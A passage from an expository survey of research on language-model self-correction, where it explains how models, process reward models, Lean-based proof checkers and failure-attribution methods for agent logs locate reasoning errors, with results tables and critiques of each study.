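With the oracle, correction added 14 to 26 points and repaired 30% to 43% of the wrong answers. The rest of the gain came before any correction. Qwen2.5 32B and the two GPT-OSS models gained 15 to 20 points from writing one thought at a time. Samanta and colleagues suggest that explicit boundaries help capable models organise their reasoning. The length limit may be a simpler explanation, since ordinary solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens and solutions written in separate thoughts could run much longer.

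Some of the repairs are probably luck, because the loop gives a model many tries and the oracle stops it at the first right answer. GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B's rise from 22% to 63% on GPQA is therefore weak evidence of skill. Eliminating options can't explain the gains on the three maths sets, though, which averaged 18 points.

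Thought-ICS also had more tries than Token-ICS, averaging 8.5 rounds compared with 4.3 on problems that needed more than one round of correction. The extra tries may explain part of its 19-point lead in accuracy. The oracle runs include no control that always restarts from the question, and the study's sampling baseline, a majority vote over ten answers, receives no verdicts.

### Early and late guesses

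As in the word-sorting trace, placing the error too late usually does more harm than placing it too early, because the error then stays in the reasoning, whereas placing it too early only makes the model rewrite some steps.

Samanta and colleagues give an example in which the model first placed its error too late in the reasoning. The problem is to find the Lorentz factor (a measure of how close particles are to the speed of light) at which two thirds of the particles would survive the trip to a detector, given that one third survive at a factor of 20. The model set up the wrong inequality in step 6 and reached an answer of about 40 in step 10. It identified step 10 as the error, continued from step 9 and reached the same wrong answer. In the next round it identified step 6, started again from step 5 with the law of exponential decay, and got the right answer of about 54.

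Another of their examples seems to show a harmless early guess, although they present it as a successful localization. The problem concerns a tournament with twice as many right-handed players as left-handed ones, in which the left-handers win 40% more games than the right-handers. The model first answered 276 games, with 8 left-handers. It then identified step 1 as the error, for confusing games won with games played. That diagnosis is wrong, because every game has exactly one winner, and the successful second attempt used the same equation. The real error was accepting 8 left-handers, who could have won at most 156 games, when the answer requires them to win 161. Restarting from the beginning still led to the right answer, 36.

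Guessing too late can be much worse than guessing too early. Suppose again that a solution takes ten steps, that a model gets each new step right 90% of the time, and that it never recovers from an error left in the text. If the first error is in step 6, an exact guess leaves five steps to write and succeeds 59% of the time. A guess of step 3 leaves eight steps and succeeds 43% of the time, while a guess of step 7 always fails because the error stays in the text. Going back further than the guessed step can therefore help. If the model's guess is exact half the time, two steps early a quarter of the time and two steps late a quarter of the time, restarting at the guessed step succeeds 41% of the time. Restarting two steps before it succeeds 48% of the time.

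In Thought-ICS, 60% to 80% of the models' guesses left a clean prefix, compared with 30% to 45% in Token-ICS. Since an empty prefix counts as clean, a high rate alone doesn't demonstrate skill. But the larger models' guesses clustered around the reference location, which suggests they were finding errors and not just choosing early locations.

The reference locations came from three models rather than people. Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini each named the first wrong step. All three agreed in 51% of cases and came within one step of each other in 74%. Where they disagreed, Samanta and colleagues took the earliest choice, which may have made some good guesses count as late. If all three models missed an early error, a late guess could count as clean. Samanta and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare the two formats and not as absolute accuracies. The comparison is also uneven,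 since only a third of the Token-ICS cases had usable positions for both the model and the reference.

The success rate was two to four times as high with clean prefixes, but the difference over all rounds was only about 5 percentage points. This implies that even a clean prefix led to a right answer in roughly 7% to 10% of attempts. Hard problems weigh heavily in these averages because they stay in the loop for more rounds. Models may also be better at locating errors in problems they can solve, so the prefix may not be the cause of the whole difference.

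### Results with the model's own verdicts

Without the oracle, the model decides whether to start a correction, and most of the benefit disappears. A single check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers (recall) and passed 66.9% of right ones (specificity). Samanta and colleagues also tried nine checks per round, with three different rules for combining them. The table gives percentages, and its last column applies the earlier break-even formula for backtracking.

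| When the loop starts a correction | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The single check objects | 68.3 | 66.9 | 10.9 | 6.2 | 36 |
| Any of nine checks objects | 94.6 | 30.9 | 21.4 | 8.1 | 27 |
| Most of nine checks object | 70.2 | 69.9 | 12.7 | 6.3 | 33 |
| All nine checks object | 34.7 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 37 |

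With a single check, the loop made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong ones. It would therefore help only a model that starts below about 36% accuracy. Requiring all nine checks to flag an error nearly halved the rate of new errors but reduced the rate of fixes by almost as much, so the break-even accuracy hardly changed.

Specificity also fell sharply in later rounds. This could happen even if the model wasn't getting worse at checking, because correct answers still in the loop after several rounds are often ones the model tends to misjudge. This is similar to the correlated verdicts in Han's cascades.

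How a loop ended was a good guide to whether its result could be trusted. When the model accepted its final answer, the loop had changed only 2.5% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.4% of the initially wrong ones. When the model rejected an answer but could find no error in it, these figures were 51.3% and 2.0%. When the loop ran out of rounds, they were 77.4% and 5.4%. Samanta and colleagues therefore went back to the model's first answer in the last two cases.

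This rule helped the GPT-OSS models most, raising the 20B version from 57.8% to 66.4%. Averaged over the eight models in the accuracy table, correction lowered accuracy by 1.2 points without the rule and raised it by 1.0 point with it, a gain that could be noise. Using the oracle's verdicts raised accuracy by 18.8 points, even though the same models located the errors and wrote the continuations. The loop therefore fails at detection. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a perfect verdict also stops the loop whenever a model reaches the right answer by luck.

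With the return rule, Thought-ICS beat two older self-correction methods, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, on every model except the smallest. The older methods started from ordinary chains of thought, so some of Thought-ICS's lead existed before any correction. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists cases in which choosing between the first and revised answers gave lower accuracy than keeping the first ones.

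Other loops also fail at detection, some by criticising correct work and others by approving wrong answers. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without reasoning training made 342 answers worse and 233 better when they reviewed their own work. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found the opposite fault. When the first answer was wrong, the checker approved a wrong answer at least once within five rounds in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by up to 17 points.

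Testing self-correction only on wrong answers can hide the harm it does to right ones. Li found that Claude 3 Haiku corrected 61% of its wrong solutions in up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, but the test included no solutions that were right to begin with.

A model trained to flag more of its errors doesn't always solve more problems. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) compared four ways of training Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself during a solution. Two of the trained models flagged 50% and 55% of wrong steps but scored below 49% on the MATH benchmark, less than the untrained model's 50.4%. The other two flagged only 33% and 36% of wrong steps and scored 51.0% and 51.7%.

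A loop can do much better than these. *BiVerify* (2026), which checks maths solutions both backward and forward, raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. It fixed 261 wrong answers and damaged 22 right ones, which by these figures is about 40% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. Forward checking alone damaged just as many but fixed 51 fewer, so adding the backward check caught more errors without causing more false alarms. The first two checks produced 85% of the gain. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that accuracy usually levelled off after one or two rounds, and that harmful changes to open-ended answers became more common as revisions accumulated.

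*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) calls localization, rather than detection, "the binding constraint", citing the 2023 study by Tyen and colleagues. Its own experiments don't test that claim because they supply the location of the error.

### Choosing where to restart during training

Locating errors becomes more important when an answer key shows whether the model's answer is correct. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems with known answers and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use the model's own guess about where its error is to decide where new attempts should begin.

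The model is given a failed attempt, told that the answer is wrong, and instructed to name the one step that caused the failure, rather than the step where it becomes visible. The model then writes several continuations from just before that step, and training favours those that succeed. The accompanying theory gives a reason to choose the restart point carefully, since if only a share $p$ of positions leave room for improvement, random restarts need about $1/p^2$ times as many samples as restarts from positions known to be improvable.

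One study compared OLMo 3 7B, a small open model from 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 on guessing where the error occurred in reasoning traces for programming problems. The traces averaged about 17 steps. Roughly half of OLMo's guesses fell at or before Claude's, and the rest were too late. This is not clearly better than chance, since random guesses would do about as well if the errors were spread evenly along the traces.

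At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases from a clean prefix and in 16.3% from a faulty one. If the prefix caused the whole difference, perfect localization would raise the overall rate from about 22.5% to 28.7%. Samanta and colleagues consider localization the main bottleneck here, which is consistent with the Thought-ICS results because the answer key was already used to detect errors.

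On programming problems, training with self-located restarts reached the same success rates two to three times faster than training with random restarts or none. On ten other benchmarks, the method scored best on seven with Qwen2.5 14B and on six with OLMo. It did no better than random restarts on olympiad problems, the kind used for training, and its lead elsewhere partly reflects unstable results from random restarts. On common-sense questions, OLMo scored 72.2% before training, 74.8% after training with self-located restarts and 56.9% after training with random ones. The 56.9% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so one bad run may account for much of the difference.

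## Trained checkers and formal proof tools

A separate model or program can locate errors in a language model's reasoning. Researchers have trained models to do this, and they have also used proof assistants, which are programs that check mathematics written in a formal language.

### A small classifier for mistakes

Tyen and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Otter to locate the first mistake in a trace. Otter is much smaller than PaLM 2 Unicorn, which generated the BIG-Bench Mistake traces. A small checker takes less compute to train than the reasoning model, and it works with any reasoning model, including commercial ones that outsiders cannot retrain. Few tasks have labelled traces, so the researchers trained the checker on four of their five tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task. The table shows the percentage of traces for which each model gave the right location.

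| Test task | Small classifier | Unicorn, reading whole traces | Unicorn, best of three prompting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Object tracking | 37.7 | 18.0 | 55.7 |
| Logical deduction | 6.0 | 6.7 | 38.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.0 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Closing brackets | 33.6 | 11.0 | 17.9 |

The paper compares the classifier with the larger model reading whole traces, and the classifier did better on four of the five tasks. It did better on three when the larger model used its best prompting method. Some skill at finding errors therefore carried over between tasks, but the classifier's accuracy of 6% to 38% is well below the 60–70% that backtracking needed in simulation. GPT-4, using its best prompting method, also did better than the classifier on every task.

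### Human labels and estimated labels

Process reward models apply the same idea with far more training data. In a common design, researchers replace the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a small part that outputs a score, then train the model to produce a score at the end of each step.

The training labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, but this is expensive. A cheaper method, which a model called Math-Shepherd used, estimates the labels from final answers. Starting after step $i$, a model writes $N$ continuations, and the step's score is the share that reach the known right answer $a^*$:

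$$\hat{v}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a^*].$$

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used eight continuations per step and tried two kinds of label. A soft label is the share of the eight that reach the right answer. A hard label is "correct" if at least one does and "wrong" otherwise.

Even this takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes another method, OmegaPRM, that uses binary search to look only for the first error. Testing every step of a 16-step trace takes 128 continuations, while a binary search takes about 32.

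Estimated labels can be wrong in both directions. In the earlier price example, Step 1 contains the false claim that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out, which gives a starting price of £96. Suppose that five of eight continuations repeat this error and answer £96, while the other three correct it and reach the right answer, £100. The faulty step then gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of "correct".

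Suppose a step is sound, but the problem is so hard that the model reaches the right answer from there only 10% of the time. There is a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) that all eight continuations fail, in which case the sound step is labeled "wrong". A faulty step from which the model recovers 10% of the time would get the same mix of labels. The estimate measures the model's chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which depends on the problem and the model writing the continuations as well as on whether the step is right.

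Zheng and colleagues measured the consequences on ProcessBench in 2024. Math-Shepherd's model averaged an F1 of 31.5, while their own model, trained on PRM800K's human labels, averaged 56.5. These two models differ in more than their labels, so Zhang and colleagues' comparison is closer because they trained the same 7-billion-parameter maths model on four sets of labels. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of final answers when each checker picks one of eight solutions, averaged over seven maths and science tests.

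| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, grade-school | F1, Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Estimated, new data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge, new data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

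Human labels gave the best average F1 with the least data. Estimated labels did best on grade-school problems but failed on Omni-MATH, where the checker trained on the new data located 12.1% of the errors and accepted only 54.4% of the correct solutions. This fits the example above, since sound steps often lead to failure on hard problems. A correct answer is also weaker evidence of correct steps on these problems.

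Zhang and colleagues then kept only the traces where the estimated labels and the judge model agreed on the error's location, about 40% of the data. Their final checkers, trained on data filtered this way, averaged 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Both scored higher than GPT-4o.

Later attempts to avoid human labels have had mixed results. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports better ProcessBench scores than sampled continuations give, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports beating a prompted judge without step labels. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker trained on automatic pseudo-labels had a very low F1, and the strongest checker was one of Zhang and colleagues' models. Artificial traces transfer poorly to maths. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision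 for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 generated symbolic traces raised average ProcessBench F1 from 4.1 to only 19.2.

### Better localization without better answers

In the table above, the checker that was best at locating errors was not the best at choosing answers. The differences in the last column are small, and a simple majority vote over the eight solutions scored 66.2%, higher than all four checkers.

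Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. A good step checker gives these solutions a low score, but a test based on final answers counts the low score as a mistake. On such solutions in ProcessBench, the checker trained on human labels located 38.2% of the errors, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 3.8%. Several published process reward models also gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests they were mainly judging the answer.

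Two 72-billion-parameter checkers show that the ability to locate errors is only loosely connected to the ability to choose correct answers. One was an outcome reward model, which learns to give a whole solution a single score. It averaged only 38.9 on ProcessBench, a test of error localization, when the researchers applied it to partial solutions, but it chose answers with 68.9% accuracy. The step checker of the same size scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and chose answers with 69.3% accuracy.

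Choosing among finished solutions is a poor test of how useful it is to locate an error, though, because it only requires ranking the solutions. An error's location should matter more when a model uses it to decide where to backtrack. The 2023 classifier study left that experiment to others, and tests of later checkers have mostly measured how well they choose among finished solutions.

### Checkers that write out their reasoning

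The process reward models above score a step without writing anything first. Newer ones write a critique and then judge the step, a design that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls generative. One version in *ScalePRM* (2025) writes a rationale before its verdict on each step. Writing first lets the checker redo a calculation or test a claim on an example.

Checkers that write out their reasoning before scoring seem to need fewer labels. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) trained a checker with 14 billion parameters on 8,000 step labels, about 1% of PRM800K. That checker did better on ProcessBench than scoring-only checkers trained on about 100 times as much data. The paper's checkers also led to better final answers on MATH-500 and AIME 2024, both when they were used to choose among finished solutions and when they guided a model as it wrote. Better localization did come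 with better answers here, although a checker with better overall judgment would improve both.

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared sources of labels for training a checker of this kind. They trained Qwen3-4B either on PRM800K or on about 10,000 proofs with step labels from the proof assistant Lean. The checker writes its reasoning, labels every step, and gives an overall verdict. For a faulty proof, most of the training reward is the share of correct steps the checker accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps it rejects, so a checker that gives every step the same label usually gets nothing from this part.

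| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels | Best of four commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| PRMBench: first error located | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench: F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| Hard2Verify: verdict on the whole solution | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench: verdict on the whole proof | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |

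Training on PRM800K gave an F1 of 83.0 here and 56.5 in 2024. Qwen3-4B already scored 74.3 before that training when it could reason in writing, which accounts for most of the difference. The better starting model and the written reasoning probably mattered more than the labels.

Lean labels helped most on proofs and hardly at all on ProcessBench's short solutions, perhaps partly because Lean rejects any step without an adequate justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The large gain on LeanPRM-Bench may overstate the benefit, because that benchmark's proofs come from the same process as the training data.

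The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to reach right answers rather than to check solutions. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its checking improved by only 0.1 points on LeanPRM-Bench and got worse on the other four tests.

Better checking again only modestly improved the work selected. When the checkers chose one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the checker trained on Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the checker trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice. The checker trained on human labels accepted about 79% of all the proofs, although people had graded only 30% as correct, so it narrowed the choice very little.

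Kong and colleagues dealt with excessive approval more directly. They trained a checker from a 35-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for explanations that matched the experts' analysis. The checker then read each proof eight times, and the proof passed only if every reading accepted it. On held-out proofs it reached an F1 of 82.1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest setting. This measure, which they call "Rough F1", appears to cover only the verdict, not the location of the error. Requiring unanimity counteracts a bias toward approval but causes more false alarms.

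### FaithSieve

Lean can also check a proof directly instead of supplying training labels. A user writes a claim and its proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. But language models write most of their proofs in ordinary prose, so something has to connect the prose to formal claims.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, built a system that does this for one small inference at a time:

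1. A language model splits each step of the proof into single inferences, without correcting anything. For each one it records the known facts and the current goal, before and after.
2. The model rates how suspicious each inference looks. The earliest suspicious one goes on to closer checking, together with up to six inferences before it.
3. The system restates each of these inferences as an explicit claim, such as "these two equations imply that a = 4/3".
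4. The model translates the claim into Lean. A separate check compares the translation with the original and sends it back if the meaning has changed.
5. The model tries for up to ten minutes to prove either the claim or its negation in Lean. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive". A simpler program handles purely numerical claims.
6. The system combines the evidence and reports the earliest original step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model makes the final decision from all the results.

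The comparison in item 4 produces a faithfulness score,

$$S_{\text{faith}} = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \cdot S_{\text{conc}}} \cdot S_{\text{hol}},$$

where $S_{\text{prem}}$ measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, $S_{\text{conc}}$ how well it preserves the conclusion, and $S_{\text{hol}}$ whether it keeps such things as the direction of an implication. Multiplying the parts means that a perfect conclusion cannot make up for missing assumptions.

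The researchers tested the system on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university textbook problems. Doctoral students had marked the first error in each faulty proof. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs correctly judged valid or faulty, while exact accuracy also requires locating the first error in a faulty proof. In the "direct" condition, the same model read the proof and identified the first error in a single pass.

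| Model and problems | Binary, direct | Binary, FaithSieve | Exact, direct | Exact, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, olympiad | 88.3 | 93.7 | 72.3 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.4, university | 87.0 | 92.5 | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, olympiad | 76.0 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, university | 76.5 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 69.5 |

With GPT-5.4 on the olympiad problems, all of the gain in binary accuracy came from fewer false alarms. The system wrongly rejected 14 of the 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 for direct judging, while each accepted 8 of the 197 faulty ones. The system also placed the error in the wrong step less often, 43 times compared with 56, so the share of faulty proofs with the error correctly located rose from about 68% to 74%. Formal evidence was more useful for confirming sound steps than for catching errors the model had missed.

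Lean accounted for only part of the improvement. On the olympiad problems, versions that split the proofs into small inferences but did not check them formally reached up to 75.7% exact accuracy with GPT-5.4 and 71.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. Formal checks therefore added about 6 points for GPT-5.4 and 3 for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, whose 20-point gain came mostly from splitting the proofs.

On a sample of 50 problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 used about 137 times as many tokens as direct judging. To test whether the extra computation explained the gain, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a similar budget on 200 BIG-Bench Mistake traces. FaithSieve reached 61.0% exact accuracy, a vote over 241 direct judgments reached 51.0%, and an elaborate system of critics and defenders without Lean reached 55.5%.

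The comparison still gives FaithSieve an advantage, because the model judging proofs directly could answer only with a step number or the word "correct". In the tests with equal budgets, the model also had its reasoning mode turned off. FaithSieve still needs to be compared with a reasoning model that can think at length about each proof, which would probably use much less compute than FaithSieve.

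### What Lean can and cannot locate

When a proof is written entirely in Lean, Lean identifies exactly which step fails. When a proof is in prose, Lean can show that a claim translated from it is false if someone supplies a proof of the negation. In one of FaithSieve's examples, a solution concludes from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14 that a = 4/3. Lean verified that this conclusion is false, which locates an error in that step. The Lean proof covers only that claim and not the paper's explanation of the example, which mistakenly gives the correct value as 4/5 instead of 8/5.

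A failed attempt to prove a claim does not show that the claim is false. The model may have run out of time, chosen the wrong Lean command or needed a definition that Lean's library doesn't contain. FaithSieve treats such cases as inconclusive. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' classifier attributed the first failure to the formal writing in over a third of the faulty proofs in their unfiltered collection. Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples of these failures and judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, depending on the kind of failure. The researchers removed all such proofs from their data.

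Checking several inferences as one claim can hide an error. If a proof derives B from A and then C from B, Lean may confirm that C follows from A by another route even though B is false. When Wang and colleagues had FaithSieve check whole steps instead of small inferences, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy on the olympiad problems fell to 60.9%, well below the accuracy of direct judging.

The translation can also be wrong. In the price example, the faulty claim is that the item started at £96. A faithful translation states that every price p with p × 1.2 × 0.8 = 96 equals 96, which Lean can refute because the solution is 100. If the translation includes p = 96 among its assumptions, the claim is trivially provable and the faulty step passes. Without a strict check for such changes, GPT-5.4's exact accuracy was 70.9%, slightly lower than when it didn't use Lean.

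Even FaithSieve's normal check accepts many unfaithful translations. Two experts reviewed 135 translated statements and judged 20 unfaithful, and the check had accepted 13 of these. Some of the 13 had extra assumptions, some were weaker than the original, and some were trivially true. Still, 89% of the accepted translations were faithful, because most of the 135 were. Errors can also disappear before translation, when a proof is split into small inferences. Experts examined 50 proofs and found that the first error was still present after splitting in only 43.

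Lean is most useful where the mathematics is already close to its formal language. FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 had an exact accuracy of 100% on 40 linear algebra problems but 60% on 30 convex analysis problems. Wang and colleagues left geometry and combinatorics out of the olympiad set because diagrams and counting arguments are harder to express formally.

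## Records of failed agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It searches the web, runs code or changes a database, and uses each result to choose its next action. Some systems combine several agents, and one usually plans the work and instructs the others. When a run fails, developers read its log to find out which step went wrong. Researchers call the automated version of this task "failure attribution."

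Agent logs differ from written solutions in ways that affect all three tasks. A step can change something outside the text, such as a booking, and deleting the step from the log does not undo the change. The logs are also far longer. Those in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) average about 287,000 tokens for web research and 617,000 for software repair, compared with 4,400 for the long chains of thought in DeltaBench. Many early mistakes also do no harm, because agents often try something, see it fail and try something else. Most researchers therefore look for the error that decided the outcome, which may not be the first.

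### Defining the decisive error

Who&When, a test set released in 2025, defines the decisive error by a counterfactual. As Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, summarise it, a step is decisive if replacing the agent's wrong action with a right one would have made the run succeed. The label goes to the earliest such step. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run that results from correcting step $t$ and letting the agents continue, the decisive step is

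$$t^* = \min\{t : \tau^{(t)} \text{ succeeds}\}.$$

Other test sets use different counterfactuals. Suppose a customer asks a team of agents to change a flight. One agent misreads the fare rules in step 3, a checking agent approves the plan in step 6, and a third agent irreversibly cancels the old ticket in step 9. Under the Who&When definition, step 3 is the decisive error because a correct reading would have made the run succeed.

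*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, which would be step 6 here. It treats a mistake as recoverable while another agent still has the job of catching it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replays the agent's changes to a database and looks for the first one that makes the goal unreachable, which is step 9. A model that understood this failure perfectly could still score zero on two of the three tests, because they differ on which step is the correct answer.

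The counterfactual is also hard to apply. If a run contains two errors that would each ruin it, and the agents would still make the second after the first was corrected, then correcting any single step does not save the run and no step qualifies. The label also depends on how good the replacement action is allowed to be. Replacing step 1 with a plan that contains the solution would rescue almost any run, so an annotator who allowed this could almost always blame step 1.

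Chance complicates it further, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *Before the Fall* deals with this by comparing two failure probabilities, one after the first $k$ steps and one from the start:

$$\Delta_k = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{first } k \text{ steps}) - P(\text{fail} \mid \text{start}).$$

If an agent fails a task 90% of the time from the start and 95% of the time after step 12, the first 12 steps did little damage and the agent probably lacks the ability to do the task. A rise from 20% to 95% would be good evidence of a serious error in those steps.

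### Who&When and three ways to search a log

Who&When contains 184 failed logs, 126 from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled and 58 from hand-built systems. Each has a label for the responsible agent and one for the decisive step. Several annotators reviewed the logs independently and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The original study tested three ways of using a model to search a log:

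- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this within that half.

According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original study reported step accuracies of 25.5% on the algorithm-generated logs and 8.8% on the hand-built ones.

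Chen and colleagues compared the same three procedures on TraceElephant, their set of logs from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. They also tested an agent that could look up parts of the log, with and without the ability to rerun the system from a suspected step. The table gives average accuracy (%) when the model was and was not given the right answer to the original task.

| Procedure | Agent, answer known | Step, answer known | Agent, answer unknown | Step, answer unknown |
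|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.2 | 28.1 | 58.0 | 22.7 |
| Step by step | 60.9 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 12.5 |
| Binary search | 38.9 | 12.9 | 37.4 | 9.1 |
| Agent that looks things up | 65.9 | 30.3 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| The same agent, with reruns | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60.6 | 27.6 |

Binary search did worst, probably because the model has to choose the correct half every time. A log of 64 steps takes six choices, so a model that chose correctly 71% of the time would reach the right step only 13% of the time. On logs from SWE-agent, a coding system, step-by-step reading found only 6.8% of the decisive steps, compared with 29.6% for reading the whole log at once. This could be because the model mistook harmless early errors, which are common in a coding agent's log, for the decisive one.

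Naming the agent is easier than naming the step, partly because of the scoring. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times, so a model can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. There are also fewer agents than steps. If four agents share 60 steps equally, a random guess names the right agent 25% of the time and the right step less than 2% of the time.

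Naming the step also takes more information. When Chen and colleagues removed each agent's inputs and the descriptions of the system, the look-up agent's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and its agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. Who&When logs contain only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from those logs.

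### Uncertain labels and current scores

Ma and colleagues reviewed the 29 Who&When logs that came from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and other tools. They considered the label uncertain in 14. Nine of these logs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible error. In five, two agents shared the blame, as when a planner told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated. In seven, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some logs had more than one problem.)

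GPT-5 named the labelled step 53% of the time on the 15 logs with clear labels and 7% of the time on the 14 with uncertain labels. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 44% to 24%. The groups are small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that bad labels explain much of the low accuracy. Prompts explain some of it too, since Ma and colleagues raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built logs from 6% to 24% by numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the annotators' instructions.

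Chen and colleagues measured agreement before their annotators discussed the cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, compared with at least 0.979 on BIG-Bench Mistake.

Methods from 2026 do much better on Who&When than the original ones. Naagarajan and Streif cite a best published step accuracy of 52% on the algorithm-generated logs and 28% on the hand-built ones. *FALAT* (Rafi and Kim, 2026) reports 46.0% and 29.1%. There are only 58 hand-built logs, so a one-point lead on them amounts to less than one log.

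FALAT follows the dependencies between steps and checks whether correcting a candidate step would be enough for the run to succeed. *DeFA* (2026) works similarly. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings in step 12, another agent compares two rankings in step 16, and step 19 gives a wrong count. DeFA traces the count back through both earlier steps and chooses step 16, which matches the label. The mistake shows up after the step that caused it, as in long mathematical derivations.

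Another way to get cleaner labels is to plant the errors. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. The location of each error is certain, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own.

### When the last step is usually the answer

A high score on agent logs can also come from a pattern in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif studied runs on τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and the final state of a database determines success. For one model in the retail setting, a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time.

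Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while it could still have reached the goal. No earlier action had made success impossible, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent stopped. Replay confirmed a decisive step in 66 of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B (11.1%). That share ranged from zero for Mistral-24B on airline tasks to 87.4% for GPT-4.1 in a later telecoms version of the benchmark.

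Much of the apparent failure to locate errors here came from an unstated labelling convention. Mistral-24B, acting as judge, chose the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline failures and 5% of another. Once the researchers told it that the point where the agent gave up counted as the error, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%, still below the accuracy of always choosing the last step.

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the accuracy of the best position-only rule from every score. On Who&When this lowers scores only a little, because always naming the first step is right for 16% of the algorithm-generated logs and always naming the last is right for 12% of the hand-built ones. The best published methods score well above both. On ProcessBench, a mathematics benchmark, position helps very little. Naagarajan and Streif ran 30 comparisons between a method and a position-only rule, and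 the method was reliably better in six, all on ProcessBench. Scores on mathematics are therefore better evidence that a model has understood the error.

Detection can also be difficult, because a failed run may end in the same polite message as a successful one. Mistral-24B labelled 99% of the τ-bench runs as failures, and its confidence in that label separated real failures from successes no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.433). A measure of how far the agent's internal activations were from those in successful runs had an AUROC of 0.787. But if 5% of runs failed and a detector using this measure wrongly flagged 10% of the good runs, three out of four alerts would be false.

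### TRAIL: listing every error

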